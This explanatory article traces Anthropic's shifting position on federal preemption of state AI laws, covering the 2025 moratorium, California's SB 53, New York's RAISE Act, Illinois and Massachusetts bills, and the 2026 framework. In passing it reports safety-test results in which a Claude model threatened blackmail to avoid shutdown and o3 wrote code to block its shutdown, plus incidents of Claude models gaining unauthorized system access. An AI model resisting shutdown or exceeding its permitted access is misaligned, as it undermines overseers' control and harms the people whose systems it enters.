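# Anthropic's position on federal preemption of state AI laws

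## Amodei's June 2025 case against a ten-year ban on state AI laws

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude artificial intelligence (AI) models, has been involved since June 2025 in a political dispute over whether Congress should stop US states from regulating AI. The company has opposed proposals to suspend state laws without federal rules to replace them, but has said it would prefer one national standard to many state ones. Most of the argument about its position concerns what a federal law would have to contain before Anthropic would accept limits on the states. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, first addressed this question on June 5, 2025, in a New York Times op-ed against a bill that would have suspended state AI laws for ten years.

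### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land." According to the Congressional Research Service's primer *Federal Preemption* (2023), a federal statute can preempt state law expressly or by implication. Preemption is implied when federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves no room for state law, when nobody could comply with both federal and state law, or when a state law would obstruct Congress's goals.

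How much power the states keep depends on the kind of federal rule. Duke University (2022) describes floor preemption as a set of minimum requirements with a savings clause, which lets stricter state laws stand. A ceiling is a federal rule that states may not exceed. If Congress required AI companies to publish their safety tests and California wanted to require an outside audit as well, it could do so under a floor but not under a ceiling that covered AI safety. A moratorium goes further than either, because it bars states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set period without putting a federal rule in their place.

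Congress has seldom blocked state laws on a new technology without setting a federal standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, trace this pattern through a century of cases. In the late 1980s, food manufacturers facing a wave of state labeling bills lobbied for preemption. They won the administration's support only after legislators wrote tough federal labeling rules, which states could enforce but not change. Carmakers opposed California's limits on exhaust fumes, but once the limits were law, they argued that California was a special case and other states need not follow it. When other states began considering their own rules, the carmakers asked for a national standard, and in 1967 Congress overrode state emission rules, with a waiver for California alone. Even when Congress quickly overrode Vermont's 2014 law on labels for genetically modified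 food, it set a federal labeling standard, though a far weaker one.

A bargain made these laws possible. Companies accepted federal regulation because they feared a growing set of state rules more, and supporters of regulation gave up state power in exchange for a federal rule. The airline law of 1978 comes closest to an exception. It cut back federal regulation and barred states from regulating "rates, routes, or services," but federal aviation safety rules stayed in force. The Constitution also limits preemption. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not forbid states to legislate in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates the private actors in it.

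### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which the House passed by 215 votes to 214. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* quotes the clause, which would have stopped states and localities from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models," AI systems or software that makes decisions automatically. States could still have passed such laws.

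Those words covered a very wide range of state laws. *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, by Maria Cantwell, listed what would become unenforceable: Colorado's duty of care against algorithmic discrimination, Utah's rule that certain businesses must tell customers when they are dealing with an AI, local bans on rent-setting algorithms, civil suits over sexually explicit deepfakes, and even states' rules for their own AI purchases. Cantwell was the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and opposed the measure, and her summary described the effect on some items, such as laws protecting performers from digital copies, as only possible. But most of the list follows directly from the measure's text.

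Senate Republicans were trying to pass the ban through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority, but the Byrd Rule keeps matters unrelated to the budget out of such bills. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, therefore turned the ban into a condition on broadband subsidies. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* explains that, under the version the parliamentarian accepted, the commerce secretary could withhold a share of $500 million in new funding from states that regulated AI. At the end of June, Cruz agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten the period to five years and to exempt general laws, such as those on child safety and the use of a person's likeness, if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

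Blackburn abandoned the deal within days. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to strip the moratorium from the bill, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. The opposition was less complete than the margin suggests, because senators had little reason to vote for the moratorium once the compromise had collapsed, and even Cruz voted to strip it. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee where the moratorium originated, promised to keep working for preemption.

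Supporters of the moratorium argued that AI rules should be uniform across the country. "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states," Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio told reporters (Fortune, 2025), and Cruz's committee warned of states "strangling AI deployment with EU-style regulation." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cited over 1,000 AI-related laws, though most of these were only bills. Reason, which was sympathetic to the moratorium, reported nearly 100 laws in force and almost 1,000 pending proposals. Supporters also argued that a United States slowed by conflicting rules would lose its lead to China, which did not have them. They included the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported that Microsoft and Meta also pushed for the moratorium and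 that it was a top priority for them.

### The op-ed's argument

Amodei published his case against a ten-year ban while the Senate was rewriting the clause, and he based it on how fast AI was advancing. He wrote that AI systems "could change the world, fundamentally, within two years," and that over ten years "all bets are off." The forecast is bold, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that nobody in 2025 could know what a state might have to regulate in 2035. A year later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei pointed out that models which had struggled with a single line of code four years earlier now did most of the programming at the large AI companies.

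Amodei's evidence of danger came from safety tests. In one Anthropic experiment, a version of Claude threatened to reveal a user's affair when it faced a shutdown. Edwards (2025), in *In 10 years, all bets are off*, reports that Amodei compared this to testing an aircraft in a wind tunnel, where engineers deliberately create extreme conditions to find faults early. He also cited a test in which OpenAI's o3 model wrote code to prevent its own shutdown, and Google's finding that its Gemini model was approaching the point where it could help people carry out cyberattacks. The public knew of these results because the companies had chosen to run the tests and publish the findings. Amodei worried that as models grow more capable, the commercial reasons to stay open may weaken, and that no federal law would then require companies to disclose anything.

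Amodei wrote that he was "sympathetic" to concerns that inconsistent state laws would burden companies or weaken the United States against China, but he called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument." Without a plan for a federal response, he argued, the moratorium would bring "the worst of both worlds," since states could not act and there would be no national policy to fall back on.

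Amodei's objection was narrower than those of most opponents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes him alongside the National Conference of State Legislatures, which called the ban an overreach that undermined "cooperative federalism." Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, opposed it because it would end experiments in the states. Such objections would still apply if Congress passed a federal law, and might even grow stronger. Amodei's would no longer apply, because he was objecting to a regulatory gap that a federal law would fill.

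Amodei had in mind a transparency statute that would require developers of the most capable models to publish on their websites how they test for serious risks and what they do about them before release. The op-ed discussed preemption only briefly. According to Edwards, the standard could supersede state laws if adopted federally, creating a unified framework. Until then, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, states could adopt narrow disclosure rules that defer to a future federal framework. Anthropic's first stated condition for preemption was therefore a legal duty to publish, without a required level of safety, an outside check on what companies published, or any government power over the release of a model.

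Both accounts use "could," which makes this an offer more than a demand, and neither specifies how much state law would be displaced. In the food labeling law, Congress replaced state rules on labels with a federal rule on labels. A federal disclosure law that displaced only state disclosure laws for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, would be similar. If it also displaced Colorado's rules on discrimination or a state's power to require audits, most of what the states lost would have no federal counterpart, and in those areas the result would be much like the moratorium. Amodei repeated in October 2025 that "a uniform federal approach is preferable to a patchwork of state laws," again without specifying which state laws it should displace (*A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, 2025).

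### The transparency proposal of July 2025

Six days after the Senate vote, Anthropic proposed details for the standard in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). The standard would cover only the largest developers. Anthropic suggests example thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital, to be combined with measures of computing power and model performance and reviewed periodically.

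A covered company would have to write a Secure Development Framework explaining how it assesses and reduces the risk that its models help create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harms, or cause harm by acting on their own against their developers' intentions. It would publish the framework, with redactions for sensitive material, and certify that it was complying. With each new model, it would also publish a system card summarizing the tests, results and safeguards. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, the full document would also require companies to justify redactions, name the corporate officers responsible and keep their frameworks for at least five years.

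The proposal would make it illegal for a company to make intentionally false or materially misleading statements about whether it complies with its own framework. Attorneys general could seek civil penalties for material violations after giving the company 30 days to correct them. Anthropic wanted to make such statements illegal partly so that existing whistleblower laws would protect employees who reported them. The proposal does not set the level of risk that a framework must achieve, so a developer that published a weak framework and followed it would face little risk of penalties.

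Anthropic deliberately chose disclosure over rigid standards. It argued that rigid standards would do harm because evaluation methods go out of date within months, and that disclosure would give policymakers the evidence to decide "if further regulation is warranted." This is a reasonable case for starting with transparency, but a much weaker one for preempting state laws with a federal standard that requires only transparency. If disclosure is meant to show whether stronger rules are necessary, a federal ceiling would leave Congress as the only legislature able to act on the findings, and Amodei said in October that he supported state action because "we can't wait for Congress to act." The July announcement offered the framework for use at "the federal, state, or international level" and set no terms for preemption.

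### The objections in Reason

The libertarian magazine Reason made its main attack on the op-ed in *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*. The article argues that regulation requested by the head of an established firm is likely to burden its rivals, and that Anthropic would face less competition if Amodei got his way. Sacks was still making the accusation of "regulatory capture" in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

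The charge that Anthropic's 2025 proposal would favor it over smaller competitors is weak. Companies would have had to publish a framework, but they would not have needed a license or been stopped from releasing a product. The thresholds left out nearly every startup. For the companies that were covered, the cost of writing a framework would be trivial compared with their other spending, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had already published something similar. Amodei added in October that harming startups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. That reply is weaker than it sounds, because customers that build on Claude are different from competitors that train their own models. A new laboratory just over the $100 million revenue threshold would have had to take on duties that Anthropic already met, which would have given Anthropic a small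 advantage. SB 53, the California law that Anthropic later supported, set its revenue threshold at $500 million. The charge is stronger after June 2026, when Amodei began asking for government power to block dangerous models, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Reason also quotes Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technology fellow at the Cato Institute, who called the blackmail test "very contrived" and pointed out that one can simply turn an AI system off. The test was deliberately contrived to examine how a model behaves when it learns of a planned shutdown, and the existence of an off switch does not answer that question. Anthropic has since disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, which makes it harder to treat such behavior as a product of the laboratory. The incidents do not confirm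 the blackmail scenario in particular, but they support the general claim that developers learn things about their models that the public has reason to know.

Mittelsteadt's better point is about the period before Congress acts. Fifty state transparency laws would be burdensome, he said, and could "actually make models less legible." If each state required its own definitions and format, companies would produce overlapping legal documents, and a reader would learn less from them than from one good report. But Mittelsteadt also thinks national transparency regulation is "absolutely the way to go," so he disagrees with Amodei about what should happen in the meantime, and on that question the evidence favored Amodei. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that in September 2025 only three states were considering bills aimed at the most advanced models, with largely similar transparency requirements. A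 company could meet most of these requirements with one published framework. If the state laws did diverge, Fu and Phillips-Robins's history shows that Congress has usually stepped in at that point.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute made the strongest objection. He wrote that the leading state proposals contained audits, algorithmic assessments, consumer disclosures and in some cases criminal penalties, so the real choice was between a "transparency-only federal floor" and "intrusive state regimes." He was right that Amodei's description of modest state disclosure laws left out much of what legislators were writing. Colorado had enacted broad duties for developers, New York's bill would have barred the release of models that posed "unreasonable" risks, and bills in California and Nebraska called for third-party audits.

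Most of the 107 AI laws that states actually passed in 2024, as opposed to those merely proposed, were narrow. Twenty-two states acted against AI-generated sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images, 17 dealt with political advertising, and many others set up study bodies or research programs. Only Colorado passed a comprehensive act, and it was already reconsidering it. The governors of Virginia and California vetoed ambitious bills, and Texas scaled back its own before enacting it. The moratorium also did not offer Chilson's alternative, since it contained no federal transparency rule. Chilson called for a floor, but the federal rule would have to be a ceiling to remove those intrusive state regimes, because a floor in the usual sense would leave them all in place.

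Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, welcomed Amodei's opposition to the ban but saw in his op-ed "an industry-scripted federal standard" that would displace state legislation. The three work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. They compared the standard to Washington state's facial recognition law, which passed with Microsoft's support and provided for optional audits where many campaigners had wanted a ban on police use. They overstate the case when they call weak regulation as harmful as none, because a disclosure law would have given the public information that companies were otherwise free to withhold. But Amodei's own premise about speed supports their objection to preemption. If AI is changing too fast for a ten-year ban on state laws, it is also changing too fast for a federal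 law that indefinitely stops states from requiring more than the disclosure practices of 2025. Congress can write an expiry date into a preemption clause, as it has in other statutes, but Amodei did not ask for one.

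## State laws Anthropic backed and preemption attempts it opposed after the moratorium

After the Senate removed the moratorium in July 2025, Congress did not pass the kind of transparency law Amodei had asked for, and state legislatures wrote the first American rules for frontier developers. Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois, and by the summer of 2026 it was campaigning for a stricter one in Massachusetts. Meanwhile, Republicans in Washington made three more attempts to limit state AI laws. Anthropic said much more publicly about the state laws than about these attempts, so its choices among state bills are the best evidence of what it thought a federal law should contain.

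### SB 53 in California

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a bill by California State Senator Scott Wiener, on September 8, 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it three weeks later. Anthropic (2025) repeated that it preferred a federal rule, but wrote that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington." It praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to hire outside auditors, be able to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk.

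Most of SB 53's duties fall on companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects whistleblowers and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not set a safety level that models must reach.

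The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

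- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out harms that build up gradually, such as thousands of small frauds. The duty to report incidents is even narrower, because a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model broke into other organizations' computers, as Claude models have done, and nobody was hurt, its developer would probably have nothing to report unless the model had also deceived the developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

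Legislators had weakened SB 53 considerably by the time Anthropic endorsed it, three days after the latest amendments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes. Legislators had dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They had also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, the figure Anthropic had suggested in July, to $500 million. The committee attributes the cuts to opponents' concerns. Anthropic was the only frontier developer it named among the bill's supporters, while trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress still opposed the narrower text.

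Anthropic also said it wanted the law improved so that developers would give more detail about their tests and regulators could update the rules as the technology changed. Legislators had just removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered, leaving a state department to make annual recommendations instead. Anthropic did not make its support conditional on the improvements it wanted.

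SB 53 also contains a possible model for fitting state and federal rules together. California may let companies meet the law's incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is substantially equivalent or stricter, but it must withdraw that permission if the rule no longer qualifies. In his op-ed, Amodei had imagined state laws that would give way to a federal standard, whereas SB 53 allows this substitution only if the federal rule is strong enough.

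### The RAISE Act in New York

New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original version would have required an annual independent audit and barred developers from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm." Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

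Anthropic did not endorse that version. Co-founder Jack Clark wrote on X that the bill was "overly broad/unclear in some of its key definitions," as quoted in Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*. He also objected to a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and said that multimillion-dollar fines for minor violations would endanger smaller companies. Assembly Member Alex Bores, one of the bill's two sponsors, replied that it covered only companies spending more than $100 million on computing, and that courts seldom impose the largest fines for minor breaches. Bores was right about small companies, since hardly any could have spent enough to be covered. Clark preferred narrow state rules on transparency, and the bill's audit requirement and deployment ban went well beyond that.

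Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with California's text almost word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that industry lobbyists had argued for the same thing because they wanted state laws to be uniform. Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

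The audit and the deployment ban are gone, and the maximum fines are $1 million and $3 million. Bores and his co-sponsor kept the 72-hour deadline and won a new oversight office that can write further reporting rules. Large developers must also file ownership details with the state and help pay for supervision.

Anthropic announced its support at the signing, after the rewrite. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that both Anthropic and OpenAI told The New York Times it was good to have similar laws in two large states. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, said the two laws "should inspire Congress to build on them." Anthropic therefore accepted the short deadline that Clark had complained about, but only in a law without the provisions that would have constrained the company most.

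### Illinois, Massachusetts and the 2026 campaign

In 2026 Anthropic began asking states for more than disclosure. Cesar Fernandez, its head of US state and local government relations, told WIRED in July that disclosure and self-reporting were "no longer sufficient safety measures" for the strongest models. He called the 2025 laws an important start but said policy had to keep up with what the models could do.

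Illinois had just enacted the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Like the California and New York laws, it requires transparency and incident reporting. From January 2028, companies with more than $500 million in revenue must also hire an independent auditor every year. The Daily Herald reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bill before it passed. Unlike SB 53 and RAISE, the bill kept its audit requirement when it became law. But the auditor mainly checks whether a company has followed its own framework and made the required disclosures, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

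A Massachusetts proposal, which the state Senate added to an economic development bill in July 2026, would go further. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, explains that independent evaluators would examine the leading developers' models for catastrophic risks at least every 120 days. They would judge the risks regardless of the developer's own guidelines. Their findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country," and Fernandez wrote that it "raises the bar on AI safety."

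Google and OpenAI opposed the Massachusetts proposal. OpenAI wanted other states to match the Illinois law, which it had endorsed. Donnie Fowler, its head of US state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart every few months. He said, "Inconsistency doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." OpenAI also argued that the reviews would delay models that could defend against cyberattacks. The reviews would follow a fixed schedule and the state could not use them to stop development, so any delay would have to come from the work of giving evaluators access. Fowler's comparison is fairer than his conclusion, because taking the engine apart is excessive for an ordinary car but reasonable for a machine whose own makers say it might cause a catastrophe.

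The proposal may still fail. The House version of the bill does not contain it, and *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that negotiators had not agreed on a text by early December. If they do not finish by January 5, 2027, the bill lapses.

Fernandez said only the federal government should be able to block the deployment of an unsafe model, though he called this an evolving conversation. By that standard, Anthropic would still object to the deployment ban in the original RAISE Act. Anthropic's campaign also covers a narrow set of issues. Maxwell Zeff, who interviewed Fernandez, pointed out that no frontier developer had made a comparable effort for state laws on job losses, data centers or chatbots' effects on children, which voters raise more often. Fernandez replied that Anthropic was already discussing such issues with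 state lawmakers.

### Whether the state laws cost Anthropic anything

Critics can fairly say that Anthropic gave up little by supporting SB 53. Anthropic itself wrote in its endorsement that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow." The company had maintained a public safety policy since 2023 and already released detailed reports on its models, so a legal duty to publish would require little change from it and would also bind any competitor that publishes less.

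Anthropic responded that voluntary practices may not last, because without the law companies might have "growing incentives to dial back" their safety work and disclosures as their models improved. In December 2025 it added that the law would keep companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition grew. This is a good reason to write existing practice into law, and the law would bind Anthropic too.

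But SB 53 binds companies less than this suggests. A company may weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that may go beyond what the law requires. California can penalize Anthropic for violating the compliance framework, but it could enforce the Responsible Scaling Policy only indirectly, for instance through the ban on misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

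The Massachusetts reviews would burden Anthropic more because evaluators it does not control could publish a finding that one of its models is dangerous, perhaps just after the company released it. Anthropic's support for that bill is therefore better evidence that it is willing to accept burdens than its support for SB 53 or the final RAISE Act.

### The defense bill, the executive order and the White House framework

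In November 2025, House Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. A preemption clause in a federal statute could have overridden SB 53 and every other state law it covered. Members of both parties objected, and in early December House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republicans would look for another bill to attach it to. Anthropic seems to have made no public statement on the attempt at the time.

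President Trump then issued an executive order on December 11 that directed the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money, as Cruz had in the Senate. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt state rules.

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. The Justice Department has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law, and a state that loses broadband money can keep its AI law. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) doubt that the FCC has the authority to override state AI laws and conclude that the administration can do little to block RAISE without Congress. They also note that a leaked draft of the order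 named SB 53 as a burdensome law, but the published version did not mention it. Hochul signed RAISE eight days after the order.

On the day of that signing, Anthropic published its plans for complying with SB 53. It called for a federal transparency framework "to ensure consistency across the country" and said it looked forward to working with Congress and the administration, but did not mention the executive order. The federal law it described was still the one it had proposed in July 2025.

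Congress could have met those terms in December 2025 by enacting something like SB 53 as a ceiling. Such a law would have prevented Illinois from requiring audits in July 2026 and Massachusetts from proposing independent evaluations, and Anthropic would have been asking states to use powers they had just lost. Amodei had argued in his op-ed that nobody could know what states would need to regulate in ten years. Anthropic's own terms were out of date within seven months of its December statement, when Fernandez said that transparency was no longer enough.

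In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework. It recommended that Congress bar states from regulating AI development but let them keep general fraud laws, child protection laws and control over their own use of AI. SB 53 and RAISE would be among the laws most at risk because they regulate developers. The framework has no legal force, and Cooley advised companies to keep complying with both state laws until Congress or the courts acted. Anthropic does not appear to have answered the framework directly, but in June Amodei wrote that Congress should not preempt state law without a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's new proposal.

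### Political spending and the Tennessee bill

Anthropic took a clearer side on February 12, 2026, when it announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group led by two former members of Congress, one from each party. The group opposes preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards, the same condition Anthropic set in its policy statements. On the other side was Leading the Future, a super PAC network backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It had raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favored light regulation, and it chose Bores, who was running for Congress, as an early target. It called the earlier version of his bill an example of the "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China overtake the United States.

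Amodei described that bargain in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same month. Patel asked about a Tennessee bill that would make it a crime to knowingly train an AI to provide emotional support, including through open-ended conversation. Amodei called the bill dumb and said the people who wrote it probably had little idea of what AI models could do. But he did not accept it as an argument for the moratorium, for the same reason he gave in his op-ed. He said he could accept Congress setting a federal standard that states could not depart from, if the standard was right.

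This accepted a ceiling more plainly than anything in the op-ed. It leaves open what would happen to the Tennessee bill, which doesn't concern bioweapons or loss of control. A federal law on catastrophic risk that preempted only state laws on the same subject would not affect the bill. To override it, Congress would also have to preempt state rules on chatbots, and Amodei wrote in June that preemption should be "surgical" and leave child safety and consumer protection to the states.

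### The case for preemption after the state laws

Supporters of preemption make a constitutional argument as well as an economic one. Andreessen Horowitz's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* argues that Congress should govern the national AI market and that states should punish harmful uses of AI within their borders. Under the dormant Commerce Clause, courts can strike down state laws that burden interstate commerce excessively, even where Congress has not acted. The firm contends that bills like those in California and New York impose costs far outside the state that passes them and do little for safety. It has a financial interest in the outcome, but it is right about the out-of-state costs. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so a California law affects products in states whose voters had no say in it.

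In October 2025, David Sacks called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). At that point, Anthropic's main contribution to state regulation was its endorsement of SB 53, which three advocacy groups had sponsored. Fernandez has said it is "hard to imagine a startup meeting" the law's $500 million revenue threshold, though WIRED named Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Mistral as young companies that might do so before long.

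The stronger complaint is that state laws conflict, but through the first half of 2026 there was little evidence of this in frontier AI law. Phillips-Robins and Singer found that New York had copied much of SB 53 and that developers did not yet face the extra burden that advocates of preemption had predicted. The remaining differences are easy to handle. For example, New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and California gives them 15 days, so a company that meets New York's deadline also meets California's. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that California, New York and Illinois had in effect created a national standard.

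The Massachusetts proposal would end that uniformity, and Anthropic is the developer pushing for the proposal. Its campaign gives supporters of preemption a better example of diverging state rules than they had in 2025. It could also help Anthropic get the federal law it wants. Food manufacturers and carmakers accepted federal standards once they feared the growing number of state rules more than federal regulation. Similarly, OpenAI and Google have more reason to accept a demanding federal law if the alternative is a new kind of review in each state. The risk for Anthropic is that they will push for a weak federal law instead, which would also remove the state reviews.

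## Anthropic's June 2026 conditions for accepting preemption

On June 10, 2026, a few weeks before Illinois enacted its audit law, Anthropic first published detailed terms for accepting limits on state AI laws. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent evaluation and legal authority to stop dangerous models, in addition to the disclosure rules it had proposed in 2025. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards* (2026) summarized the position as a call to leave state rules alone until Congress passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Anthropic's 2026 terms are much more demanding than its earlier ones, but it left lawmakers to choose how strong enforcement should be, so it is hard to tell exactly which law it would accept.

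### Why Amodei no longer thought transparency was enough

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay Amodei published with the framework, explains the change. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could foresee that AI might help someone build a biological weapon, but not what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. Laws written then might have missed the real risks. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own safety policy. Under a fixed list of requirements, items that matter little can take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. He therefore favored disclosure until there was better evidence.

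He decided that Claude Mythos Preview had provided the evidence. The Anthropic model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. "Now the risks are clearly here," he wrote. He compared AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, and proposed regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with technical tests and the power to block or reverse the release of models that fail them.

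The evidence was much stronger for cyberattacks than for the other dangers. Amodei wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind." This is still a good argument for mandatory tests, since a developer would discover through testing that a model had become dangerous. The comparison with aviation is inexact, however, because an airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers, whereas the framework does not require anyone outside the company to approve a model before its release.

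### The preemption clause

In the framework's single paragraph on preemption, Anthropic writes that Congress should not preempt state law unless it enacts a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework" for catastrophic risks. It adds that states should keep full authority to legislate until then.

Even with such a law in place, Anthropic wants Congress to displace state rules only in the "specific frontier governance functions" it has expressly chosen to occupy. Anthropic's examples are testing models for catastrophic risks, licensing evaluators and closely related reporting duties. If Congress required tests for bioweapons risk, a state could no longer impose its own tests of the same models for that risk, but it could still regulate chatbots for children or discrimination in hiring. Amodei's op-ed had not specified how much state law a federal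 standard should displace, and this condition largely answers that question.

The clause also rules out implied preemption outside those functions, so even a detailed federal law on testing would not preempt all state AI regulation. If the boundary of a federal function is unclear, courts should rule in favor of the states.

That last rule could decide cases, because companies often try to stretch preemption clauses. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted a California ban on selling certain pork. California had regulated sales, but the Court found that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which the federal statute did not allow states to do. An AI developer could similarly argue that a state law on chatbots is really a rule about how to train models. Anthropic's rule of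 interpretation would make that argument harder to win.

Finally, a developer that complied with the federal law would get no immunity, safe harbor or presumption against liability under state law. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital's network, the hospital could still sue the developer for negligence, and the developer could not win simply by showing that it had passed its federal evaluation. This condition could cost Anthropic a lot of money, which suggests that the company is not only trying to escape state law.

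### What Congress would have to enact in return

The framework would apply to companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ computing operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. SB 53's computing threshold is ten times higher, and its revenue test excludes laboratories that spend heavily but have little revenue. The duties cover four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

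Covered companies would publish a safety framework, certify every year that they were following it, and release a system card with each significantly more capable model. At least every six months, they would publish a risk report estimating how much danger remained after their safeguards. The report would have to cover models a company used only internally if these were substantially riskier than the ones it sold.

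Within six months of the law's enactment, each company would have to start regularly engaging at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the company's most capable models and publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company's main claims. It could not have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic acknowledged that companies might look for the most lenient evaluator. As possible remedies, it suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign them at random in high-stakes cases. Bullock expects the same problem in Illinois, where developers will choose and pay their auditors, and auditors will compete to cause the least trouble.

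On some points the framework is weaker than existing or proposed state law. It would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois allow three, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It also lacks California's shorter deadline for emergencies. The Massachusetts proposal sets a fixed schedule for evaluations, while the framework requires only that companies engage evaluators "regularly." Because the clause compares a federal law with the framework and not with the state laws being replaced, Congress could satisfy the clause and still loosen the rules in those states.

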